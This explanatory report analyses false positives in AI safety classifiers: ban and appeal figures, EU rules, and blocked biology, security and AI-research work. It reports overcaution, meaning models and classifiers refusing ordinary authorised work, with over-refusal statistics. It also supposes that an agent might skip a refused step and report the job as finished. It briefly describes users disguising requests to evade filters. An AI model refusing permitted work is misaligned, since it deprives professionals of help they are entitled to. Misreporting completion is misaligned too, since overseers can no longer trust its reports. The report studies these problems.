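In the original example, the odds are 500 to 1 that the account is a professional's. To make the odds even, a reviewer would need other evidence that is 500 times as likely to appear for a malicious user as for a professional.

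Users' stated aims are easy to read, but users can easily fake them. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions. All three refused one and carried out the other. An open statement of criminal intent is strong evidence, since few professionals would write one except in a test or in fiction. A claim to be doing authorised work is much weaker evidence, because attackers can make it too.

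The target can be more informative, since a request to break into a named hospital looks worse than a request to break into a practice machine. But penetration testers also work on other people's systems, and their permission is usually in a contract that isn't part of the classifier's input. An attacker can also describe a victim's network as a practice machine.

Requests that escalate over time may show that a user is carrying out a plan. The user might first scan a network, then look for a flaw, then ask for an exploit and a way to copy files. But an authorised test often follows the same order, because its purpose is to imitate an attack. Escalation is stronger evidence of misuse when it doesn't fit the job the user described, such as when a student who asked for help with homework starts asking how to break into a particular company.

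Attempts to get around the filter may be weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem, because US tax investigators made a similar assumption and were often wrong. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately staying below that amount to avoid a report is a crime called structuring. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the tax agency's watchdog, examined cases in which investigators had seized money mainly because of such patterns. In 252 of the 278 cases where the auditors could tell, they found no sign that the money came from crime or was involved in any other illegal activity. Avoiding a report was therefore poor evidence of another crime, even though the investigators were often right that people were doing it. Of 229 owners whose interviews the auditors reviewed, 166 admitted to staying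 under $10,000 on purpose. Some had an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry or keep, some were following advice from bank staff, and some wanted to avoid the paperwork.

Innocent users have an even better reason to rephrase a blocked request, because Anthropic tells them that editing the message before retrying often helps. If 90 percent of malicious users and 45 percent of professionals rephrase after a block, rephrasing has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and changes the odds in the example from 500:1 to 250:1. How the user rephrases is stronger evidence. Removing an unnecessary detail is ordinary editing, while asking for an answer with brackets between all the letters makes little sense except as a disguise. People who test AI safeguards for a living also use such disguises, but there are far fewer of them than programmers frustrated by a block.

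Identity verification can be strong evidence that a flagged user is a professional, but the lack of it is only weak evidence that the user is malicious. Suppose half of professionals verify themselves and only 1 percent of malicious users manage to. Verification would then raise the odds that an account belongs to a professional rather than a malicious user 50-fold, from 500 to 1 to 25,000 to 1. The lack of it would only about double the odds that the user is malicious, because half of professionals haven't verified either. Verification also proves only who opened the account, so a thief who steals a verified professional's login benefits from it too.

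## How often are bans mistaken, and how can they be challenged?

Outsiders can't tell how often AI companies ban the wrong people, but Anthropic publishes figures that give a rough minimum. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in every 270 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because more than 96 percent of the bans were never appealed.

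### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the same three counts for every half-year since July 2024. The last three columns of the table are ratios of these counts. They are approximate, partly because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
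| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

A successful appeal is good evidence that the ban was wrong, although Anthropic may sometimes forgive a real violation. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in the first half of 2026, rather than 42,000. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do. The true number could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

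It also matters who owned the banned accounts. Suppose nine in ten belonged to spammers or automated sign-up programs, none of which appealed. Every appeal would then have come from the other 1.14 million accounts, and Anthropic would have reversed about one in 27 of their bans. The published totals are equally consistent with every account belonging to a real person.

A ban can be mistaken even if the appeal was rejected. The reviewer may have only the same ambiguous conversation that led to the ban, with no proof, for example, that a penetration tester had permission. If reviewers wrongly rejected 30 percent of valid appeals, the 42,000 reversals would imply 60,000 valid appeals. Some of the 398,000 appeals may also have been undecided when Anthropic counted them. If a quarter were, the success rate among decided appeals would be about 14 percent.

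Anthropic could estimate the error rate much better by having independent reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans, including ones that nobody appealed. If they judged 50 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5 percent, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The estimate would still depend on the reviewers' judgement, but not on who decided to appeal.

### Why did bans rise so much in 2026?

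Bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have changed what it counts. In its reports for late 2024 and early 2025, it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). This could explain some of the increase in late 2025, but the list stayed the same during the much larger increase that followed.

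The broader list also makes the total harder to interpret, because the total can include teenagers below the minimum age, people in unsupported countries, and criminals writing ransomware. Anthropic doesn't publish separate totals for these groups, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bans followed repeated classifier flags.

The ten million additional bans probably affected many real people, unless the owners of fake accounts also appealed in bulk. Appeals rose from about 52,000 to 398,000, almost in proportion to the bans. If the additional bans had all hit automated accounts that never appeal, the number of appeals should have stayed about the same.

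Child abuse material accounts for very little of the increase. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up about 0.13 percent of the total.

The success rate of appeals also tripled. At the late 2025 rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 reversals, but Anthropic reported about 42,000. Its detection systems may have become less accurate, or its reviewers more generous. A single faulty batch of bans, later reversed, could also explain the increase.

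Figures from other companies don't help much. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions in its European data and may record several actions against one piece of content, so its suspension totals can't be compared with Anthropic's bans. Google published a European report for the first half of 2025 that covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot.

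### The Codex fault of February 2026

Some mistakes come from software bugs and affect many accounts at once. In February 2026, OpenAI was rerouting requests that looked like a cybersecurity risk from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrongly flagged some users because of a bug, according to connorshinn's comment on usefulposter's *OpenAI requires ID verification for GPT-5.3-Codex, silently reroutes requests*, a forum post linking to an OpenAI employee's message. The commenter added that OpenAI appeared to have fixed the bug and that most people didn't need to do anything to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex.

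At least one customer had to use technical logs to work out what was happening. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user with a paid plan wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different that afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had completed a request on the evening of February 12. The writer of a later message reported that the rerouting returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. One log isn't enough to tell whether the bug or an ordinary flag caused a particular switch.

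Other customers were angry that they weren't getting what they paid for. A commenter on usefulposter's link said that charging for one model and supplying a worse one without consent was stealing. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user accused the company of locking people out through "false triggers about cybersecurity".

OpenAI's public guidance from that period treated wrongful flags as a calibration problem. OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command in Codex. The guidance didn't mention the bug or its repair. Someone flagged because of OpenAI's bug might have had to submit an identity document to regain access to the stronger model.

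Individual complaints are also a slow way to find this kind of fault, especially when many users don't know they have been rerouted. The company can find it sooner by monitoring the overall rate of flags. If it normally reroutes one account in 1,000 and the figure jumps to one in 50 overnight, a software fault is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in misuse. The company could then restore all the affected accounts at once.

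### How to appeal

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users challenge a ban, but neither promises a decision by a particular date.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How to appeal a ban | Log in with the banned account and fill in a form | Use the link in the notice, or a form if the email is unavailable |
| Who reviews it | The Safeguards team | An OpenAI team |
| Time limit for a decision | None given | None given |
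| Stored work | The user can usually export it, sometimes with restrictions | Not covered in the appeal instructions |
| Paid time | Not covered in the appeal instructions | Support answers refund questions during a temporary suspension |

OpenAI says its notice to the user includes the reason for the restriction and the next steps. A user who has received separate notices about a suspension and another measure has to use the link for the decision they want reviewed. Someone appealing a warning or a closure should include their user and organisation IDs, relevant information about their activity, and an explanation of why the decision was wrong. If somebody else may have used the account, OpenAI also asks for the dates and what the user has done to secure it.

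The notice doesn't always seem to help. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user suspected that OpenAI's systems had mistaken administrative commands for an attack. The user wrote that the deactivation message contained no appeal link, only an instruction to contact the help centre with questions. The user had replied to the email and then asked on the forum for somebody to review the case, but another participant explained that the forum generally doesn't handle account problems. One user's report doesn't show how often OpenAI leaves out the link.

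A vague ban notice makes it hard to write a good appeal. Suppose a security engineer is banned over one of the 600 conversations they had that month. If the notice gives only a broad category, such as cyber abuse, the engineer has to guess which conversation to explain. A date and a short description of the request would let the engineer point to the contract that covered the work, or notice that a colleague had been using the account.

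On its appeal page, Anthropic tells users to expect slower replies than normal "due to our recent launch and an increase in email volume". The same notice was there in March 2025, so long waits may be fairly common.

Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 66,000 hours over those six months, or the time of roughly 65 full-time reviewers. That volume gives a company a strong incentive to automate the decisions or spend very little time on each one. Neither company explains in its appeal instructions how much of the review is automatic or whether somebody new looks at the case.

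In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* promised only that the team would respond "as promptly as possible". Speed matters most for short restrictions, such as OpenAI's seven-day limits on API access to its cyber-capable models, because an appeal that takes eight days would succeed only after the limit had expired.

A researcher may have months of notes, drafts and code in an account, and losing them can be worse than losing access for a few days. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete the account, although it may limit what they can export depending on the violation. This limit is sensible because a full export could give a weapon-maker the answers that led to the ban. But a wrongly banned toxicologist could lose the conversations that would support an appeal.

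### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has the strongest general rules on account bans. It was written mainly for social networks, online shops and search engines, so some of its protections fit chatbots better than others.

Article 17 requires a company to give clear and specific reasons when it suspends or closes an account because of what the user posted or sent. The company must state the facts it relied on, the law or term it thinks the user broke, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must do this by the time the restriction starts, if it has the user's contact details. A message saying only "you violated our policies" would not meet these requirements. The article excludes deceptive bulk advertising, and it may not cover bans for other reasons, such as being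 under age.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge and online. The company has to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision doesn't bind the company.

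Article 23 deals with repeat offenders. A platform must suspend users who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. It has to judge each case individually and consider at least four things:

- how many illegal items the user posted in a given period
- what proportion of the user's posts they made up
- how serious they were, including their consequences
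- what the user intended, where the platform can tell.

Considering the proportion of violations as well as their number is less unfair to heavy users than a simple strike count. Article 23 also requires platforms to publish a policy that includes examples of the facts they consider and the length of suspensions. Publishing such a policy would be a large change for Anthropic and OpenAI, which use unpublished thresholds.

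However, most of the flags that worry security professionals wouldn't count under Article 23, because writing an exploit with the system owner's permission generally isn't manifestly illegal, though it may break a company's rules. The article also requires platforms to suspend users in certain cases, but doesn't stop them from suspending others under their own terms.

### Do these rules cover chatbots?

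The Act places different duties on different kinds of service, and a chatbot can belong to more than one kind.

| Duty | Services it applies to |
|---|---|
| Apply the terms of service diligently, objectively and proportionately (Article 14) | All intermediary services, including search engines |
| Give reasons for restrictions (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store information for users |
| Handle complaints (Article 20) and follow the rules on repeat offenders (Article 23) | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public |
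| Assess risks and undergo independent audits (Articles 34 and 37) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

A chatbot that saves conversations looks a lot like a hosting service, but the complaint rules are harder to apply to private conversations, which don't reach the public. The rules fit better where users publish something, such as in OpenAI's catalogue of GPTs, custom chatbots that people build and share.

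Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of the Claude.ai service. The report's overview doesn't list those aspects, but it mentions blocking illegal web addresses through an outside search provider, which suggests that web search is one of them. The report doesn't cover the API, so a European business that loses API access after repeated flags can't assume Anthropic accepts that the Act's rules on giving reasons and handling complaints apply to its case.

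OpenAI's European report covers more, including ordinary ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT search, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of its video generator Sora. It doesn't list the API or Codex as separate services. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't specify which ones in its cover letter.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer users' questions (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold for designation.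 Anthropic reported that its EU user numbers were well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't itself give banned users a right to reasons or to a complaint. The Act gives those rights to users of hosting services and online platforms, not search engines as such. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now apply to the search function as risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, independent audits, access to data, and transparency reports. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

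The new duties could still reveal more about mistaken bans. The Act requires very large services to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information. Auditors or the Commission could reasonably ask how often OpenAI's safety systems cut innocent people off from search. Article 15 already requires reports to include indicators of automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received under Article 20, how long they took to decide them, and how many of their original decisions they reversed.

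For now, a user's rights depend heavily on the product. A user in Denmark whose account OpenAI closes over a GPT in its public catalogue has a strong claim to a specific explanation and a supervised review. A Danish penetration tester who loses API access because of flagged exploits has a much weaker claim under Articles 20 and 23, and may have to rely on OpenAI's support team.

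## What do false positives cost researchers and other professionals?

False positives waste professionals' time, and in some fields they remove most of the benefit of paying for a stronger model. Biologists have probably lost the most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and it still doesn't recommend the model for professional biology. The filters have also interrupted security workers, AI researchers and people with medical questions. The kinds of work affected are fairly clear, but the amount of work lost is much less so.

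### Biology and medicine

Scientists started complaining within a day of the launch. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus on June 10. The question got a normal answer by the time the article came out, so Anthropic may have been loosening the filter long before its August update.

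Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". According to the software company Hyrax (2026), Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of connected services such as IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections. If he is right, rewording his question could not have helped, and anyone with similar connections would have had the same problem.

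False positives also affected programmers who write software for biologists. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to help rewrite Salmon in a different programming language. Salmon is a widely used program for working out which genes are active in a sample. Patro had prepared a detailed plan with instructions for testing, but the classifier flagged it immediately. Opus had already helped Patro convert several similar programs. Patro lost some preparation work and the use of the stronger model, but the new version of Salmon was eventually finished.

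A small, unsigned test from soon after the launch gives a better idea of how broad the filter was. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, each in a separate Claude Code session. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
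|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that the classifier was stricter on school biology. The test used the first 15 questions in each subject, which may not be typical of the rest, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely unless the classifier was blocking most school biology.

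The mathematics results also fit Famulare's explanation. Those questions went through Claude Code too and none was blocked, so the tool's standard text wasn't enough to cause a flag by itself. The names of Famulare's own connected services could have made the difference.

In August, Anthropic announced an 85 percent drop in biology fallbacks. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* later described this more narrowly, as the drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A drop limited to those requests might not help working scientists. Suppose that out of 100 biology fallbacks, 90 came from everyday questions and 10 from laboratory research. If the update removed 85 of the everyday ones and none of the others, the total would fall by 85 percent, but the laboratory would notice no change.

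How much an update reduces total fallbacks depends on what people use the product for. If biology caused 60 percent of the fallbacks in a chat app and 10 percent in a programming tool, an update that cut biology fallbacks by 85 percent would reduce total fallbacks by 51 percent in the app but only 8.5 percent in the tool.

Fable still passes virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus, so researchers could be missing valuable help. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* repeats Anthropic's statement that the version with fewer safeguards sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic has since reported that nearly half of the proteins designed by Mythos 5.1 attached to their targets, compared with 10 to 15 percent typically in the field. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but its users get Opus for this work. They lose the difference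 between Mythos and Opus, which may be much smaller than the difference between Mythos and ordinary practice.

The filters were still interfering with biology work in November. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, had the newer model build a web page that turns a sentence into DNA and reassembles it from short fragments. The page worked on the first attempt, so genetic vocabulary alone no longer seems to trigger a block. But Turner warned readers that they would likely hit a guardrail if they tried "any real bio work".

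Doctors probably gained more from the August update than laboratory scientists did. Before the update, the classifier blocked about half of the medical exam questions in the MMLU test, including one about how quickly muscles recover their energy stores after hard exercise. Anthropic says healthcare professionals will now get more help with clinical tasks. But a doctor treating a poisoned child still needs to know toxicology, and Anthropic hasn't explained where clinical care ends and restricted toxicology begins. It's also impossible to tell from exam questions whether the blocks delayed anyone's treatment, especially since Opus could usually have answered instead.

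### Cybersecurity

Complaints from programmers and security workers rose in April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with stricter filters. According to SC Media, users said the filters flagged ordinary software development, work on protein structure, and cybersecurity teaching materials.

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), security practitioner Graham Helton describes asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something like saving a change. Claude Code refused and said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy. Attackers can use hooks to run hidden code, so the classifier may have treated the request as dual-use research instead of ordinary programming. Anthropic loosened the filters for Helton a few days later through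 its verification programme.

Other blocks are harder to explain. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a user complains that the filter blocked requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!". The blocks reportedly became more frequent when the user repeated a prompt. Something else in the conversation, or in the text Cursor sent with it, might have caused the flags, as with Famulare's "hello!". The user also entered two different model versions on the form, so it isn't certain which model was involved. OpenAI had a comparable problem in February, when a software fault wrongly moved some Codex users to a weaker model.

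Fable 5 drew more complaints from professionals who defend computer systems. CSO reported that Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had seen Fable decline routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, describes weeks of testing with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia. They found that even a hint of cybersecurity switched the session back to Opus 4.8, as did some questions unrelated to security. When Roccia asked for a review of a program that scans dark web sites, the session switched immediately.

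These people are experienced and know whether their own requests were legitimate. But Lee and O'Connor both work with SANS, so their accounts are not fully independent. O'Connor also liked the model, calling it an "easy button" for people whose work has nothing to do with security.

After Fable returned in July, the complaints spread to ordinary programming. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users on Reddit and elsewhere said the filters blocked many software development tasks. This fits Anthropic's warning that its new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

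Anthropic loosened its rules with Fable 5.1. It says the new safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, and that people using Claude Code can expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. These are different measures, because some interventions are correct. Part of the reduction comes from a change in policy, since Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

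The benefit also depends on the job. Programmers checking their own code for flaws should see a large improvement, but penetration testers should see much less, because Fable 5.1 still passes requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus. It also passes requests to find flaws in compiled programs to Opus, which affects people who check commercial software from the outside, since they often don't have the source code.

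### When defenders explain what they are doing

Older tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, use harmless questions that sound alarming. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 requests that students made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Every request was part of an authorised defence.

The team tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) and measured the models' own refusals, not blocks by separate classifiers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often today's products block people, but they are more useful for identifying which legitimate requests get refused.

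The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. These figures count vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, which the team detected by searching for typical phrases. The rates varied much more by task than by model.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% |
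| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words like "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. However, these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on alarming words and claims of permission scored 0.57, while predictions based on a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted more to subjects that resembled attacks than to particular words, so a defender who swaps "exploit" for a milder term may still be refused.

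Saying that the work was authorised didn't help either. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. People may mention permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern, so the team removed the claims of permission from the requests that had them. Refusals of those requests fell to 13.7 percent.

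This is better evidence that the explanations themselves increased refusals, but the numbers are small. The rates imply that only about 130 requests mentioned permission and that removing the claims prevented about ten refusals. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 percent for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of permission, seems to come from only about ten requests.

Attackers also claim to have permission, but ignoring the claim would be enough to protect against a false one. Treating honest users as more suspicious because they explained themselves adds little protection. The problem could be worse for automated security agents, because their instructions often describe what they have permission to do. An agent might also respond to a refusal by skipping the step and reporting that the job is finished, whereas a person can reword the request.

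### AI research

The classifier for frontier AI development affects fewer people, and they have at least been able to see its flags since Anthropic dropped the hidden version. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, objected to any blocking of research on language models. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), he called such research harmless and pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

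Understanding AI reports that academic critics feared the restriction would stop them from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. A university group that studies how large models learn may need to build training software much like a company's, and the code doesn't show whether the group will publish its results or sell a competing product.

People who use AI to study disease could set off both the biology classifier and the AI development classifier. Mythos 5.1 made seven open-source biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast by rewriting code for their chips, and Anthropic estimates that this cuts computing costs by 30 to 60 percent in some analyses. A university laboratory that wanted the same help from Fable might set off either classifier or both. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained, "Working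 on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you". This overstates the restriction, because a flagged user still gets an answer from Opus.

Some people who praised Fable agreed that its filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### How often does this happen?

Individual complaints show that errors occur, but not how often. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If only one in 1,000 of them got an absurd refusal, at least 18,000 people would have reason to complain, so even rare errors could produce many complaints. On the other hand, most people who lose a few minutes to a filter probably don't report it.

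Anthropic's launch figure, fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, covers far more people. But it includes both correct and mistaken flags, and an average doesn't show differences between fields.

Outside tests of Fable show how large those differences can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives two sets of results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. In one set, Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and in the other, each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

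| Test | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Refusals hardly changed the overall score, but they moved Fable from second place to 94th on the science test. If the other answers stayed the same, the gap means Fable refused at least 38 percent of the science questions, since Opus must have answered that many correctly in its place. Vals AI also saw refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on about 8 percent of a broader set of tasks, most of them in science.

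These tests have the advantage of counting successes as well as failures, but they describe Fable in June, before Anthropic revised its filters. Other systems can have much lower false positive rates. In SecureBio's tests, neither of the two OpenAI models refused more than 5 percent of benign biology requests. The questions were different, so the results can't rank the two companies precisely, but they suggest that blocking most of biology was Anthropic's choice rather than something every developer had to do.

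The amount of work lost also depends on what each flag interrupts, as well as on the number of flags. In the MMLU test, blocked questions produced errors instead of answers from Opus, and such an error can stop a larger job shared by several agents. A security analyst who gets 20 flags a day and spends two minutes on each would lose 40 minutes a day. An epidemiologist who gets one flag a month could lose more time if that flag ruins a long analysis.

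Campbell and colleagues recommend measuring how refusals affect professionals' work. A good way to do this would be to give randomly chosen professionals the same model with either standard or looser filters, then compare how long they take and how good their results are. Anthropic could run this trial with people it has already verified, giving some Fable and others Mythos.

### Indirect costs

People who expect to be blocked may stop asking. A virologist who has seen three refusals might use Fable to edit grant applications and do the virology without it. Flag counts don't include these unasked questions, so the filters can look more accurate than they are. If half of the virologists stop asking about viruses, the number of flags falls even though the classifier hasn't changed.

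The wording of a refusal may add to this effect. Helton's error message and the ones in the MMLU test said that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy. Anthropic bans people for repeated violations, so a student who gets this message after asking about giraffes could reasonably worry about losing their account. The company blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and a message that said so would be more accurate and less frightening.

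Others may move to models with fewer restrictions. O'Connor notes that GLM and similar Chinese models, which anyone can download, lack Western-style cybersecurity filters. The best of these models are some months behind the strongest American ones, so a defender who switches gives up some capability. The Chinese models also restrict subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government. O'Connor warns that an attacker could hide text on such subjects inside malware so that a Chinese model refuses to analyse it. In principle, hidden biology vocabulary could block an analyst using Claude in the same way.

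Attackers can switch too, and they don't have to follow an employer's rules about which models to use. Campbell and colleagues argue that filters can therefore burden defenders more than attackers. Like the objection to wide safety margins, this argument is weaker where only the best models can help an attacker. It also doesn't follow that many people will abandon the filtered models. Claburn quotes the founder of Abliteration.ai predicting that people won't accept such restrictions for long, but the founder's company helps customers remove them.

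Research results also become harder to reproduce. The question about protein was treated differently within days, and repeating the MMLU test now would probably give very different numbers. The name "Fable 5" stayed the same, so a researcher needs to record the date of each test as well as the model. Fallbacks add to the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable did alone and 17.6 percent for those its safeguards diverted to Opus. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, where a careless tester could miss it.

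In the tests Anthropic published for Fable 5.1, Opus completed most of the tasks that the safeguards interrupted, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, interrupted tasks scored zero.

### Would waiting have been better?

Anthropic defended its broad biology filter by saying that a more precise one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, and the dates support this. Fable was available from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, and the better biology classifier arrived on August 7. If Anthropic had waited for the better classifier, people in other fields would have lost about 40 days of use.

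Most biologists would have gained little from the delay, because they would have spent those weeks using Opus, as they did with the filter. The broad filter wasted some of their time on failed attempts, and in the MMLU test people got an error where Opus would have answered. But these drawbacks seem small compared with keeping the model from everyone else.

The argument is weaker for mistakes that Anthropic could have found quickly. Testing Claude Code with a few ordinary scientific services connected might have revealed Famulare's problem before launch. The question about protein started working within days, so fixing that kind of error didn't necessarily take months.

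The argument also doesn't cover the professional work that Fable still blocks. More time to train the classifier won't solve that problem if a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker need the same answer.

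## Does verified access solve the problem for legitimate users?

Verified access solves much of the problem for established security teams, but it does less for people who work alone, and in biology it is open mainly to vetted institutions. The provider checks who the user is instead of inferring intent from the request. A vaccine developer and a weapon-maker can ask the same question, but their employers and past work might show which is which.

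OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) both cite this ambiguity as a reason to verify people who do security work.

Suppose 1,000 people want help writing exploits, of whom 990 are professionals and 10 are criminals. Without a check, the provider can help all of them or none. Now suppose half of the professionals apply and pass a check, but only 1 percent of the criminals do. The provider can then help 495 professionals and would let in about one criminal for every ten groups of this size. That is much better than either alternative, but the other 495 professionals are still blocked. The value of verified access to legitimate users therefore depends heavily on how many of them can pass the check.

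### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined two older programmes, Project Glasswing and the original Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing, which began in April, provided access to Claude Mythos for organisations that secure critical software. CyberScoop reported that it started with roughly 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser filters on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The new version covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. It does not change Fable's filters, but members can use Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

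According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, members get one of three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating attackers | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
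| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
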